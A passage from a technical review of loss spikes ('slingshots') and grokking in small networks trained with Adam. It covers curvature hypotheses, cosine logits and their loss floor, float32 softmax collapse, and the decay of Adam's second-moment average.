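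The first claim holds at most for networks without regularisation. With weight decay, the same division network reached comparable validation accuracy much sooner and without clear slingshots. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) credits Nanda and colleagues with showing in 2023 that slingshots are not necessary for grokking. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) reports that capping the length of the gradient to try to shrink the spikes slowed generalisation but did not prevent it.

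Even without regularisation, slingshots and grokking could occur together because of a shared cause. A large $\epsilon$ and SGD both make late training very slow, so a network that shows neither within half a million steps may not have moved far enough for either. On the separate question of whether the spikes themselves help, Barron and colleagues found that a corrected loss function removed them and sped up grokking in networks with weight decay.

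### The curvature hypothesis

Thilak and colleagues proposed that the classifier's norm keeps growing until the loss surface becomes strongly curved, and that Adam then amplifies updates in directions with small gradients, which abruptly moves the weights to a different region.

They supported this with a quadratic example. Take one weight at a distance $e$ from the minimum of a parabola with curvature $a$, so that its gradient is $ae$. Without moving averages, Adam's update gives

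$$e_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\eta a}{a|e_t| + \epsilon}\right) e_t$$

As with gradient descent, the fraction has to be smaller than 2 for the weight to get closer to the minimum. It is largest right next to the minimum, where it approaches $\eta a/\epsilon$. Convergence is therefore certain from any starting point if

$$a < \frac{2\epsilon}{\eta}$$

At a learning rate of 0.001, this gives the curvature limits listed with the epsilon sweep. The team reasoned that a deep network with a small $\epsilon$ can settle only in a very flat minimum, and that a slingshot occurs when it fails to reach one. A larger $\epsilon$ would allow more curvature and so remove the slingshots.

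The example is weaker support than it looks, because a weight that breaks the condition does not by itself produce a spike. Suppose the curvature is 1, which is 50,000 times the limit for $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, and the weight starts at a distance of 0.0003 from the minimum. Its next step is almost one learning rate long and takes it to −0.0007, and the following step returns it to about 0.0003. The weight never settles, but it stays within one learning rate of the minimum, and its loss never exceeds 0.0000005. Something else has to turn this oscillation into a jump back to misclassified examples.

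The curvature measurements also leave the cause of the spikes open. The team computed the curvature along the optimiser's own update $u$, which is $u^\top H u / \|u\|^2$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, this curvature peaked briefly whenever the classifier's norm levelled off. But it would peak then whatever had set off the spike, because a training example that suddenly falls back from a margin of 16.6 to the decision boundary contributes about four million times more curvature than before. To be the cause, the curvature would have to rise before the loss does. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* reports that one direction of very large curvature dominates the others between slingshots, which is some evidence that it does.

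Ma, Wu and E had already reported spikes of this kind in *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2020). They trained a network with full-batch Adam on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes and saw large spikes repeatedly late in training. They derived the same limit, $2\epsilon/\eta$, for the curvature at a minimum. However, they used squared error, whose curvature stays positive when the network fits its data perfectly. They noted that cross-entropy may avoid the problem because its curvature vanishes near the minimum.

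Thilak and colleagues used cross-entropy, so this objection applies to their results. For a single weight vector and 128 features of size 1, the curvature at a margin $m$ is about $128\,e^{-m}$, which falls below 0.00002 at a margin of 15.7. So by the criterion of the quadratic example, a growing margin should eventually make Adam stable, unless the features or the rest of the network raise the curvature faster than the margin lowers it.

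### Flat cores and steep walls

A newer version of the hypothesis avoids this objection because it concerns the loss a full step away from the current weights. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, trained a one-layer transformer on division modulo 53, stopped just before a spike, and computed the loss at many points along the direction of Adam's update. The loss followed a flat parabola close to the minimum but rose very steeply a little further out.

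Cross-entropy alone produces this shape. When the network is confident, each wrong class adds about $e^{-m + as}$ to the loss, where $m$ is the correct class's lead over it, $s$ is the distance that the weights move, and $a$ is how fast the lead shrinks as they move. At one low point of the loss before a spike, the leads averaged 17, while the slopes $a$ had a standard deviation of 230,000. A parabola therefore approximated the loss well only within a distance of about 1/230,000. Tang and colleagues found that this flat region narrows during training until an ordinary update reaches the wall. The next update can therefore raise the loss sharply even when the curvature at the minimum is almost zero.

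They also tested whether a parabola behaves like a network by mapping which settings of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ lead to spikes in each. In the division transformer, spikes appeared when $1 - \beta_2$ was below roughly $2.21\,(1-\beta_1)^{0.92}$. On a parabola, the boundary was about $15.6\,(1-\beta_1)^{3.07}$. The 2022 experiment used $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $1 - \beta_2 = 0.02$. At that $\beta_1$, the transformer's boundary is 0.27, which correctly predicts spikes, and the parabola's is 0.013, which predicts none.

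This makes some form of steepness a plausible part of the cause. But a lead of 17 is close to the point where the 32-bit loss rounds to zero, so we can't tell from this example whether a steep wall or a rounding error was the trigger.

### Whether growth is the cause

In the 2022 runs, fast growth of the classifier regularly came before a spike, and runs without spikes lacked the cycle of growth and plateau. This is consistent with growth causing the spikes, but also with the two having a common cause. Once a network has fitted its data, its gradients become tiny. Under Adam, tiny gradients let the classifier keep growing and also shrink the divisor that determines the size of the next step. The classifier would then grow before every spike even if its size played no part in triggering one.

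Separating these readings would require changing only the norm, for instance by lengthening the classifier by hand in a stable run. Thilak and colleagues did not do this, and each setting they varied (the optimiser, $\epsilon$, the moving averages) affects both the growth and the size of Adam's steps. Their runs that limited the norms with weight decay or cosine logits come closest to such a test, but those remedies also limit the margin and hence how small the gradients can get. Lyu and Li's run with SGD had already suggested that large margins alone are not enough to cause spikes.

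The paper left open why the norm stops growing and called its account of the trigger a hypothesis. It also argued that keeping weight norms from growing uncontrollably may be the most important factor for improving generalisation, and that there are probably more efficient ways to do this than waiting for a slingshot.

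## 2022: bounding the norms with weight decay or cosine logits

Thilak and colleagues tried to stop the classifier's norm from growing, either with weight decay or with a classifier that uses only the directions of its vectors. They wrote in the main text that training was stable with either method. In their appendix experiments, however, weight decay removed the slingshot cycle but did not make training smooth, and the direction-only classifier was stable only at some settings and on some tasks.

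### Weight decay

The team trained the transformer with AdamW on division, addition and multiplication modulo 97, using weight decay between 0 and 1. Stronger decay removed the slingshots, but the training loss settled at a higher value than without decay. The loss and accuracy curves still jumped at decay values of 0.1 and 1, and the classifier's norm became more erratic with stronger decay. The team concluded in the appendix that weight decay does not reduce instability and that alternatives are needed.

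This contradicts the main text's claim that the network does not become unstable with weight decay. Both could be true if the main text refers only to full slingshot cycles, but the appendix is the better guide because it describes the curves themselves.

Weight decay may not have been enough because it limits norms only loosely. With a decay setting of $\lambda$, Adam's steps balance the shrinkage from decay when a weight has a size of about $1/\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 1$ no weight can stay far above 1. A class vector with 128 weights could still have a norm of 11.3. With features of norm 2, its logits could reach 22.6, so margins could exceed the 32-bit rounding threshold of 16.6. Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to keep margins below this threshold in most practical training. However, Barron and colleagues saw margins reach it repeatedly on addition modulo 31 with $\lambda = 1$.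 Strong decay can also destabilise training by making weights too small.

### Cosine logits

The second remedy divides the features and every class vector by their own norms before multiplying them. The product is then the cosine of the angle between them, and dividing it by a temperature $\tau$ gives the logit:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{w_c \cdot h}{\|w_c\|\,\|h\|} = \frac{\cos(w_c, h)}{\tau}$$

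In the three-class example from the first section, the cosines were 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6. At a temperature of 0.1 the logits are 8, 6 and −6, the same as after doubling the features in the ordinary classifier. With cosine logits, however, doubling the features does not change the logits. To lower the loss further, the network has to turn the features toward the class 1 vector or turn the other class vectors away.

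Cosine logits came into wide use in face recognition. A face recognition system has to compare people who were not in its training data, and it does so by comparing the directions of their feature vectors. In *NormFace*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2017) also normalised the features and class vectors during training. They found that the loss then stayed high because cosines alone are too small to serve as logits, so they multiplied the cosines by a scale, the inverse of the temperature. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) subtracted a fixed amount from the correct class's cosine during training, so that the correct class had to win by a clear margin.

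Thilak and colleagues trained their transformer on half of the division table at temperatures of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At low temperatures the network fitted the training data better, but the loss and the norm became unstable. The best compromise was 0.25, where the network fitted its data, trained steadily and still grokked, without visible slingshots.

On multiplication, 0.25 also gave almost perfect validation accuracy. On subtraction the network generalised almost perfectly at 0.25 too, but training became unstable very late, which was visible in the norm of the weights. This must have been the norm of the raw weights, because normalised class vectors always have length 1.

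### The loss floor

Cosine logits always lie between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$, so the loss cannot fall to zero. Its minimum depends on how far the correct class's cosine can exceed the others.

Suppose there are $K$ classes with unit vectors $w_c$, and let $\bar w$ be the average of these vectors. For an example of class $t$ with unit features $h$, the average lead over the $K-1$ other classes is

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,(w_t - \bar w) \cdot h$$

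The lead is largest when $h$ points along $w_t - \bar w$. It then equals $K/(K-1)$ times the distance between $w_t$ and $\bar w$. The average squared distance of unit vectors from their mean is $1 - \|\bar w\|^2$, which is at most 1. With equally many examples per class, the average lead therefore cannot exceed $K/(K-1)$. The loss curves upward as a function of the leads, so for a given average it is lowest when all leads are equal. This gives

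$$\text{loss floor} = \log\left(1 + (K-1)\, e^{-\frac{K}{(K-1)\,\tau}}\right)$$

Training reaches the floor when the class vectors are spread out symmetrically and each example's features point along the vector of its own class. With three classes, the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, so any two have a cosine of −0.5 and the lead is $K/(K-1) = 1.5$.

Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features*, give the same bound and prove that, if the classes are balanced and there are at least as many feature dimensions as classes, only the symmetric arrangement attains it. They don't claim the bound as new, but they also prove that, under similar conditions, the loss has no bad local minima that could trap gradient methods if the features can move freely. The division task nearly fits these conditions, with 128 feature dimensions and 97 classes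 that each occur 96 times in the full table. For these sizes the proof covers temperatures down to about 0.004, so a poor local minimum is unlikely to explain trouble at 0.1.

The table applies the formula to the five temperatures of the 2022 experiment, with 97 classes. The last two columns give limits for a single example.

| Temperature | Loss floor | Probability of the correct class at the floor | Highest possible loss | Largest possible margin |
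|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.58 | 2.8% | 6.6 | −2.6 |
| 0.75 | 3.26 | 3.9% | 7.2 | −1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.62 | 7.3% | 8.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 37% | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 99.6% | 24.6 | 15.4 |

At a temperature of 0.25, for example, the exponent is $97/96/0.25 = 4.04$. Since $e^{-4.04} = 0.0176$, the 96 wrong classes add 1.69, and the lowest possible loss is $\log(1 + 1.69) = 0.99$. A network that guesses has a loss of $\log 97 = 4.57$. At a temperature of 1, the best possible network improves on this by only 1. The better fit at low temperatures therefore comes largely from the formula.

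A high temperature also makes spikes smaller. At a temperature of 1, no example can have a loss above 6.6, whereas at 0.1 the limit is 24.6. A loss curve can therefore look more stable at a high temperature even when the network makes the same mistakes.

### Perfect accuracy with a high loss

Accuracy depends only on whether the correct class has the largest logit, so a network can classify every example correctly with little confidence. In the symmetric arrangement at a temperature of 1, the correct class has a probability of 2.8% and each of the 96 wrong classes has 1.0%.

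Yaras and colleagues show that accuracy can be higher even when the loss is much higher. They optimised two-dimensional features directly for 100 classes with five examples each. Without normalisation, the average loss was 1.63 and the accuracy was 49.9%. With normalisation at a temperature of 1, the loss was 3.84 and the accuracy was 100%. Spacing 100 directions evenly on a circle gives this loss, because neighbouring classes are only 3.6 degrees apart and the correct class gets a probability of 2.147%, against 2.143% for each neighbour.

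In real networks, the high floor did not harm accuracy either. Yaras and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at a temperature of 1, where the floor is 3.61. On unseen images, an 18-layer network reached 58.6% accuracy with normalisation and 55.3% with a penalty on the norms. A 50-layer network reached 56.4% and 48.9%, respectively. These runs used SGD, so they don't provide evidence about spikes under Adam.

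On CIFAR-10, Yaras and colleagues reached perfect training accuracy only at temperatures between about 0.1 and 10. (Their parameter multiplies the cosine, so it is one over the temperature used here.) Training was fastest between 0.1 and 1, and the features came closest to the symmetric arrangement at about 0.2, near the 0.25 of the division experiment.

The main drawback of a high floor is that the network's probabilities greatly understate how often it is right. Engineers can correct this after training by choosing a new temperature on held-out data, which doesn't change the ranking of the classes.

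### Rounding error cannot explain the instability

The bound on the logits also limits the margin of each example. The correct logit is at most $1/\tau$ and each of the others is at least $-1/\tau$, so the log of their summed exponentials is at least $\log(K-1) - 1/\tau$. Therefore

$$m \le \frac{2}{\tau} - \log(K-1)$$

With 97 classes and a temperature of 0.1, this limit is $20 - 4.56$, or about 15.4, which is below the rounding threshold of 16.6. An example can reach the threshold only if the temperature is below 0.094. Most examples stay far below the limit. At the floor, the margin is only 5.5 at a temperature of 0.1, and the temperature would have to fall to about 0.048 for the margin to reach 16.6.

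Something other than this rounding error must therefore have caused the instability at 0.1. This is even clearer for the subtraction run, whose margins could not exceed 3.4 at a temperature of 0.25. This is an inference from the formula, because Thilak and colleagues did not examine rounding error.

The inference assumes 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the threshold is about 5.5, and a network at a temperature of 0.1 could just reach it. The order of the additions can also matter, because a program that adds the 96 small terms to 1 one at a time could round all of them away once every wrong class trails by about 16.6. At a temperature of 0.1, that requires a lead of 1.66 between cosines, and the geometry of unit vectors allows at most one of the 97 classes to lead all the others by that much.

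### Other possible causes

The raw weights are one possible cause, because nothing limits their size any more. Cosine logits don't depend on the norms of the class vectors, so a vector's norm affects only how far a step turns it. If Adam changes each of the 128 weights of a class vector by 0.001, the vector moves a total distance of 0.011. A vector with norm 1 then turns by at most about 0.011 radians, which changes a logit by up to 0.011 at a temperature of 1 and by up to 0.11 at a temperature of 0.1.

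A longer weight vector changes direction less per step, so growth of the raw weights should make training steadier over time. Barron and colleagues add that each loss spike lengthens the weights before a normalisation layer, which unintentionally lowers the effective learning rate. The effective steps would grow only if the raw weights shrank, which can happen under Adam because its steps need not be perpendicular to the weights. The weight norm changed erratically on the subtraction task, so shrinking weights remain a possible explanation for the instability there.

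Curvature is another candidate. With ordinary logits it vanishes as the margins grow, but cosine logits have their minimum at a finite margin, where curvature remains. At the symmetric solution, turning an example's features away from their class vector raises the loss with a curvature of

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{(K-1)\,\tau^2}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. For 97 classes this is 0.99 at a temperature of 1, 2.6 at 0.25 and 0.04 at 0.1. The gradient is zero at this point even though the network is unsure of its answers, since the remaining error could only lengthen the vectors, and normalisation removes length. Adam can therefore end up with tiny gradients where the loss is still curved. This is the situation in which the quadratic example of Thilak and colleagues may never settle.

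Liu and colleagues saw similar instability with label smoothing, which trains the network toward a probability slightly below 1 for the correct class and so also puts the minimum at finite logits. Label smoothing removed the spikes caused by rounding error but introduced new ones, which they attribute to curvature that no longer vanishes. Something similar could explain the late instability on subtraction at temperature 0.25, but not why division stayed stable at the same temperature.

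It explains the trouble at 0.1 less well, because the curvature at the solution is about 60 times lower there than at 0.25. Away from the solution the order is reversed, since the curvature with respect to the correct class's cosine is $p(1-p)/\tau^2$, which peaks at 25 for a temperature of 0.1 and at 4 for 0.25. At a low temperature the loss is therefore almost flat around examples that the network fits well and steep around those it nearly gets wrong, as in the network for division modulo 53, whose loss had a flat core and steep walls. High curvature alone need not disrupt training, though. Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch training the curvature after Adam's division typically settles at the stability limit.

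The step size may be the simplest explanation for the trouble at a temperature of 0.1. *Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) studied ordinary logits divided by a temperature $\tau$. Under SGD with learning rate $\eta$, this division multiplies both the gradients and the logits' response to each weight change by $1/\tau$, so the effective learning rate early in training is $\eta/\tau^2$. Adam divides out the gradient's scale, which leaves $\eta/\tau$. At the same learning rate, Adam should therefore move the logits 2.5 times as fast at a temperature of 0.1 as at 0.25.

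Agarwala and colleagues report less stable learning at very high temperatures, which seems to be the opposite of the 2022 result. But they tuned the learning rate separately for each temperature and found the best value was proportional to temperature, so their high-temperature networks trained with very large learning rates. Thilak and colleagues describe no such adjustment. By this rule, a learning rate of 0.001 at a temperature of 0.25 would correspond to 0.0004 at 0.1. Repeating the unstable run with the lower learning rate would test whether the learning rate explains the difference, and repeating it with the loss in 64-bit arithmetic would test the argument about rounding.

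### Norm or logit size

Bounding the weight norm of an ordinary network also bounds its logits, so the 2022 experiments cannot show which of the two matters. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) separated their effects on the delay before grokking. Truong trained small two-layer networks on modular addition, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1, and rescaled the weights to a fixed total norm after every step. The networks used ordinary logits divided by a fixed temperature.

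On addition modulo 59, raising the fixed norm by 15% made grokking take about 3.4 times as long, with the median time rising from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Truong then kept the norm at the higher value and raised the temperature step by step from 1 to 1.7, which makes the logits smaller. The delay shrank until it was shorter than at the original norm. Returning the logits to their original size removed 83% of the extra delay, and 89% in the same experiment modulo 97.

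Truong also trained networks at twelve combinations of norm and temperature. The size of the logits alone explained 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking time, and adding the norm explained only another 1 to 2%. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed with temperature, so a higher temperature did not simply speed up all of training. The result depends on the loss function. With squared error, where the targets fix the size of the logits, a larger norm still delayed grokking, but only about half as much and through some other mechanism.

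Under cross-entropy, then, the norm delayed grokking mainly by making the logits larger. This suggests that raising the temperature may give much of the benefit of a smaller norm. Truong measured grokking, not loss spikes, so the norm may matter more for stability.

### Choosing, learning and capping the temperature

The formula for the loss floor can also be turned around to choose a temperature. For the correct class to reach a probability of $p$ at the floor, the temperature has to be

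$$\tau = \frac{K}{(K-1)\,\log\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}}$$

*CosFace* gives the equivalent rule for its scale. For the correct class to reach a probability of 99%, the temperature can be at most 0.16 with 10 classes, 0.11 with 97 and 0.065 with 50,000, about the vocabulary of a small language model. A temperature that works for one number of classes can therefore be too high for another. A language model would need a still lower temperature, because it usually has far fewer feature dimensions than tokens and cannot arrange its token vectors symmetrically. The rule only describes how confident the network can become and does not guarantee stable training. Training on division was stable at a temperature of 0.25, where the correct class can reach 37% on average, and unstable at 0.1.

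Ordinary logits need a different rule, because a temperature does not bound them. The network can offset a high temperature by making its weights longer. Agarwala and colleagues got better results on every architecture they studied by tuning the temperature between 0.1 and 100, and the best value was often far from 1. Hasegawa and Sakai (2025), in *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification*, propose a formula that avoids the tuning. They add a batch normalisation layer just before the classifier and set the temperature to

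$$0.7239\sqrt{M} - 4.706$$

where $M$ is the number of feature dimensions. This gives 3.5 for 128 dimensions and 11.7 for 512. These values are far above the 0.25 of the division experiment because ordinary logits tend to grow with the number of dimensions. Batch normalisation gives each feature a typical size of about 1, so the whole vector has a norm of about $\sqrt{M}$, and dividing by a multiple of $\sqrt{M}$ does part of the work of normalising the features. Hasegawa and Sakai chose the constants for accuracy on unseen data and not for stability.

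Training can also set the temperature. Hamilton, Shelhamer and Freeman (2020), in *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should Be a Likelihood*, optimise it together with the weights. It can be one number for the whole data set, one number per training example, or a value that the network predicts from its input. On photographs of house numbers, the network predicted the highest temperatures for blurry and badly cropped images. Hamilton et al. argue that learning the temperature does not give the network a trivial way to reduce its loss, because a lower temperature reduces the loss on correct answers but increases it on mistakes.

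That trade-off disappears once the network classifies every training example correctly, because a lower temperature then reduces the loss on every example. A learned temperature therefore keeps falling, and the logits grow without limit, as they do when the norms are free. If Adam trains the logarithm of the temperature with a learning rate of 0.001, the temperature can fall from 0.25 to 0.048 in about 1,700 steps. At 0.048, with 97 classes, the margin at the floor reaches 16.6.

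CLIP, a network from OpenAI that matches images with captions, uses a learned temperature. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) started it at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01, so that training never multiplies a cosine by more than 100. They reported that this limit was necessary to prevent unstable training. It does not rule out rounding error, because with 32,768 captions to choose from in each batch, the margin could in principle reach 190 at a temperature of 0.01. The limit does bound how strongly a small change in direction can move the logits.

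## 2023 to 2025: rounding error and Adam's memory come under suspicion

Thilak and colleagues suspected the growing classifier but could not say what triggered the spikes. Over the next three years, researchers also looked at rounding error in calculating the loss and at Adam's running average of squared gradients. Both matter most when margins are large and gradients are tiny.

### Slingshots from a less precise loss

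Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their main network had one layer and no normalisation, and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, it memorised those pairs within about 1,400 steps and generalised after around 10,000.

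Two-layer versions went through clear slingshots, but many one-layer networks grokked without them. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also led to grokking in some runs. A typical one-layer network with no regularisation did not grok. Nanda and colleagues concluded that grokking does not need slingshots if something else regularises the network, and guessed that slingshots regularise it when nothing else does.

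The experiment most relevant to the cause is described in one sentence of their appendix. They produced slingshots in a one-layer network by calculating the loss less precisely, without changing the size of the weights or the optimiser's settings. They suggested that many gradients round to zero, which widens the differences in scale that Adam has to handle, but they did not work out how this would lead to slingshots.

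Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues point out in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that slingshots can disappear at higher precision, in 64-bit arithmetic. Networks trained on modular addition with small random batches still had loss spikes in 64-bit arithmetic, but the spikes were rarer and milder.

### How addition loses small numbers

A computer stores a number in scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. A computer that kept four decimal digits could store 0.0004 exactly, as $4.000 \times 10^{-4}$. But 1 + 0.0004 is 1.0004, which has five digits, so the computer would round the sum to 1.000 and lose the small number. Prieto and colleagues call this an absorption error, in which $a + b$ comes out as $a$ even though $b$ is not zero.

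A 32-bit floating-point number (float32) has 24 significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent above 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$, or about 1.00000012. Addition rounds to the nearest representable number, so adding a positive number up to half that gap to 1 gives exactly 1. Float32 can still store such small numbers on their own, down to about $10^{-38}$.

With $p$ binary digits, a number vanishes when added to 1 if it is at most $2^{-p}$. The loss for one example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the logit margin, so its small term vanishes when

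$$m \ge p \log 2$$

| Format | Binary digits | Next number above 1 | Margin at which $e^{-m}$ vanishes | Probability of the correct class there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 1.0078 | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| float16 | 11 | 1.00098 | 7.6 | 99.95% |
| float32 | 24 | 1.00000012 | 16.6 | 99.999994% |
| float64 | 53 | $1 + 2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 36.7 | $1 - 10^{-16}$ |

Barron and colleagues use the thresholds 5.5, 16.6 and 36.7. Liu and colleagues put the float32 threshold at $23 \log 2$, about 16, because they count the whole gap between 1 and the next float32 number rather than half of it. They also compare the correct logit with the largest incorrect one instead of using the margin. Between 16 and 16.6, ordinary rounding raises $e^{-m}$ to $2^{-23}$, so the loss is slightly wrong but not yet zero.

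### Softmax collapse

Programs that compute softmax cannot simply exponentiate the logits, because $e^z$ exceeds the largest float32 number once $z$ passes about 88. They first subtract the largest logit from all of them. When the network is right, the correct class then sits at 0 and every other class $j$ at $z_j - z_t$. The exponentials add up to

$$1 + \sum_{j \ne t} e^{z_j - z_t} = 1 + e^{-m}$$

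This is where a confident network runs into the absorption error. Once the sum rounds to 1, three things follow:

1. The loss is $\log 1 = 0$.
2. The correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, so its gradient, the probability minus the target, is $1 - 1 = 0$.
3. Each wrong class keeps its gradient of $e^{z_j - z_t}$. The program never adds this number to 1, so it stays accurate until margins approach 88.

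Prieto and colleagues named this softmax collapse. For example, if the logits are 9, −9 and −9 and the first class is correct, subtracting the largest logit gives 0, −18 and −18. Since $e^{-18}$ is about $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$, the two wrong classes together add $3.05 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1. That is about half of what float32 needs to register a change, so the sum rounds to 1.

| Quantity | Exact value | Standard float32 code |
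|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials | 1.0000000305 | 1 |
| Loss | $3.05 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| Gradient of the correct class | $-3.05 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| Gradient of each wrong class | $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$ |

An error of this size would hardly affect SGD. With a learning rate of 0.001 and features of size 1, it would change a weight by about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, which would also be rounded away if the weight were a float32 number near 1. Prieto and colleagues saw this second kind of absorption when they trained with SGD on modular addition. As gradients shrank, more and more updates left the weights unchanged.

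Adam is different because it rescales gradients. At a margin of 16.6 the gradient is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, six times Adam's default $\epsilon$. If that gradient persists, Adam still moves the weight by 86% of the learning rate at every step, so collapse removes an almost full-sized update.

Grokking experiments come close to this threshold. Nanda and colleagues' main network ended with an average loss of about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ on all pairs or unseen pairs, which corresponds to a margin of about 15.2.

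### Adam's decaying divisor

Adam multiplies its averaged gradient by $\eta / (\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon)$, where $\hat v$ is the average of squared gradients. While gradients stay near zero, $\hat v$ shrinks by roughly the factor $\beta_2$ at every step, so $\sqrt{\hat v}$ shrinks by roughly $\sqrt{\beta_2}$. With the default $\beta_2$ of 0.999, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ falls tenfold in about 4,600 steps. With the 0.98 used in the 2022 experiments, this takes about 230 steps.

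Suppose $\sqrt{\hat v}$ and the learning rate $\eta$ are both 0.001, so the multiplier is 1. If $\sqrt{\hat v}$ then decays to $10^{-8}$, the default value of $\epsilon$, the multiplier rises to 50,000. This decay takes about 1,100 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.98$. The multiplier's upper limit is $\eta/\epsilon$, or 100,000, the figure that Liu and colleagues cite.

Barron and colleagues combine this with collapse to explain the slingshot cycle in networks that reach the threshold. Margins rise until all examples in a batch have collapsed. Gradients then nearly vanish, and Adam's divisor decays. Weight decay, or the leftover gradients of the wrong classes, eventually pulls a few examples back below the threshold, and the gradient of their correct class returns abruptly. Adam divides it by the now tiny divisor and takes a large step, and the loss spikes. The resulting large gradients restore the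 divisor, and the cycle starts again.

The multiplier of 100,000 makes the step sound larger than it is. It applies only to gradients much smaller than $\epsilon$, because a larger gradient raises its own divisor at once. Late in training, no sequence of gradients can make Adam move a weight by more than

$$\eta \, \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\,\sqrt{1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2}}$$

in one step (this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). That is 7.3 learning rates with the default settings and 1.7 with $\beta_2 = 0.98$.

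The danger is that a tiny gradient can trigger a step of normal size. With $\beta_2 = 0.98$ and a fully decayed divisor, a returning gradient of $6 \times 10^{-8}$ moves a weight by a third of the learning rate on the first step. If $\sqrt{\hat v}$ were still $10^{-5}$, the same gradient would move it about 500 times less. The multiplier affects the whole network, so small gradients from a few examples can move many weights at once.

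This explanation fits the 2022 pattern. SGD has no divisor, Adagrad's divisor never shrinks, and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ limits the multiplier to 100. The explanation does not fit the disputed slingshots with both of Adam's decay rates set to zero, because Adam then has no memory to decay.

The small network that learned whether three bits have an odd sum was first trained with the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every example is right by a set amount. After the network had fitted its data, Adam's average of squared gradients fell exponentially. Weight decay then shrank the weights until some example was no longer right by that amount, and the next updates were larger than those at the start of training. In the same run, the gradient twice came back without causing a slingshot, possibly because the average had not yet fallen far enough. With cross-entropy, the gradient never reached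 zero, but the average still fell exponentially.

Resetting Adam's averages shortly before each slingshot made the spikes much smaller but did not eliminate them. This is better evidence than the timing that the averages contribute to the spikes, because a reset changes neither the weights nor the loss function.

### Spikes without rounding error or growing norms

Adam's memory can cause loss spikes even without softmax. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, ran Adam on the parabola $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. Gradient descent converges on this curve at any learning rate below 2, but Adam failed to converge even at much lower rates. Its loss fell steadily and then shot up.

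At every learning rate they tried, the spike began when $\eta/\sqrt{\hat v}$ reached about 38. The parabola's curvature is always 1, so this matches Adam's stability limit of $38/\eta$ from the first section. The divisor $\sqrt{\hat v}$ shrinks along with the gradient, so the curvature after division keeps rising. With a lower learning rate, the spike still occurs, but at a smaller divisor. They also proved that, without momentum, a gradually falling learning rate does not avoid the instability if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1.

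In one run, the crossing came at step 782. The weight then began to swing more widely around the minimum, and the gradient grew, but not fast enough to raise the divisor and restore stability in time. The new average is $0.99\,v + 0.01\,g^2$, which is smaller than the old one as long as $g^2$ is below $v$. The gradient started out far smaller than $\sqrt v$, so the divisor kept shrinking by about 0.5% per step until step 845. By then it had shrunk another 27%, and the loss had already spiked. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, the divisor followed the gradient closely, and the loss only oscillated.

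The only weight in this example shrinks toward zero, and the loss has no softmax. So the loss can spike under Adam without a growing norm or softmax collapse. These spikes are small in absolute terms because the weight never moves more than a few learning rates from the minimum. In a network, the damage from the same instability depends on how steep the loss is nearby.

Bai and colleagues looked for the same sequence of events in real networks:

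- In a two-layer network that learned a function of 50 inputs, the largest curvature after division crossed the limit at epoch 179. The loss spiked at epoch 184, when the curvature along the gradient crossed it too. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.1 at that moment prevented the spike.
- A transformer with about 10 million weights had seven spikes. Before each one, the average of squared gradients in some layers shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly the $\beta_2$ of 0.999. The curvature along the gradient stayed above the limit for three steps in a row at all seven spikes and at no other time.
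- In a language model with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, a lower $\beta_2$ led to fewer spikes.

The last result matters most for practice, since it comes from an intervention in a fairly large model. But lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.9, the value used for the 10-million-weight transformer, both shortens Adam's memory and cuts the largest possible step from 7.3 learning rates to one. The experiments don't show which change helped. Bai and colleagues note that the shape of the loss and Adam's divisor probably act together in large models, and that nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

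### What happens without collapse

Prieto and colleagues asked why networks without weight decay often fail to grok. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, using AdamW without weight decay. When the training set was large enough, accuracy on unseen pairs began to rise, then stopped rising when a large share of the training examples had collapsed. This happened earlier with a float32 softmax than with float64, and earlier still with float16. With only 40% of the pairs for training, collapse came before the network had made any progress on unseen pairs.

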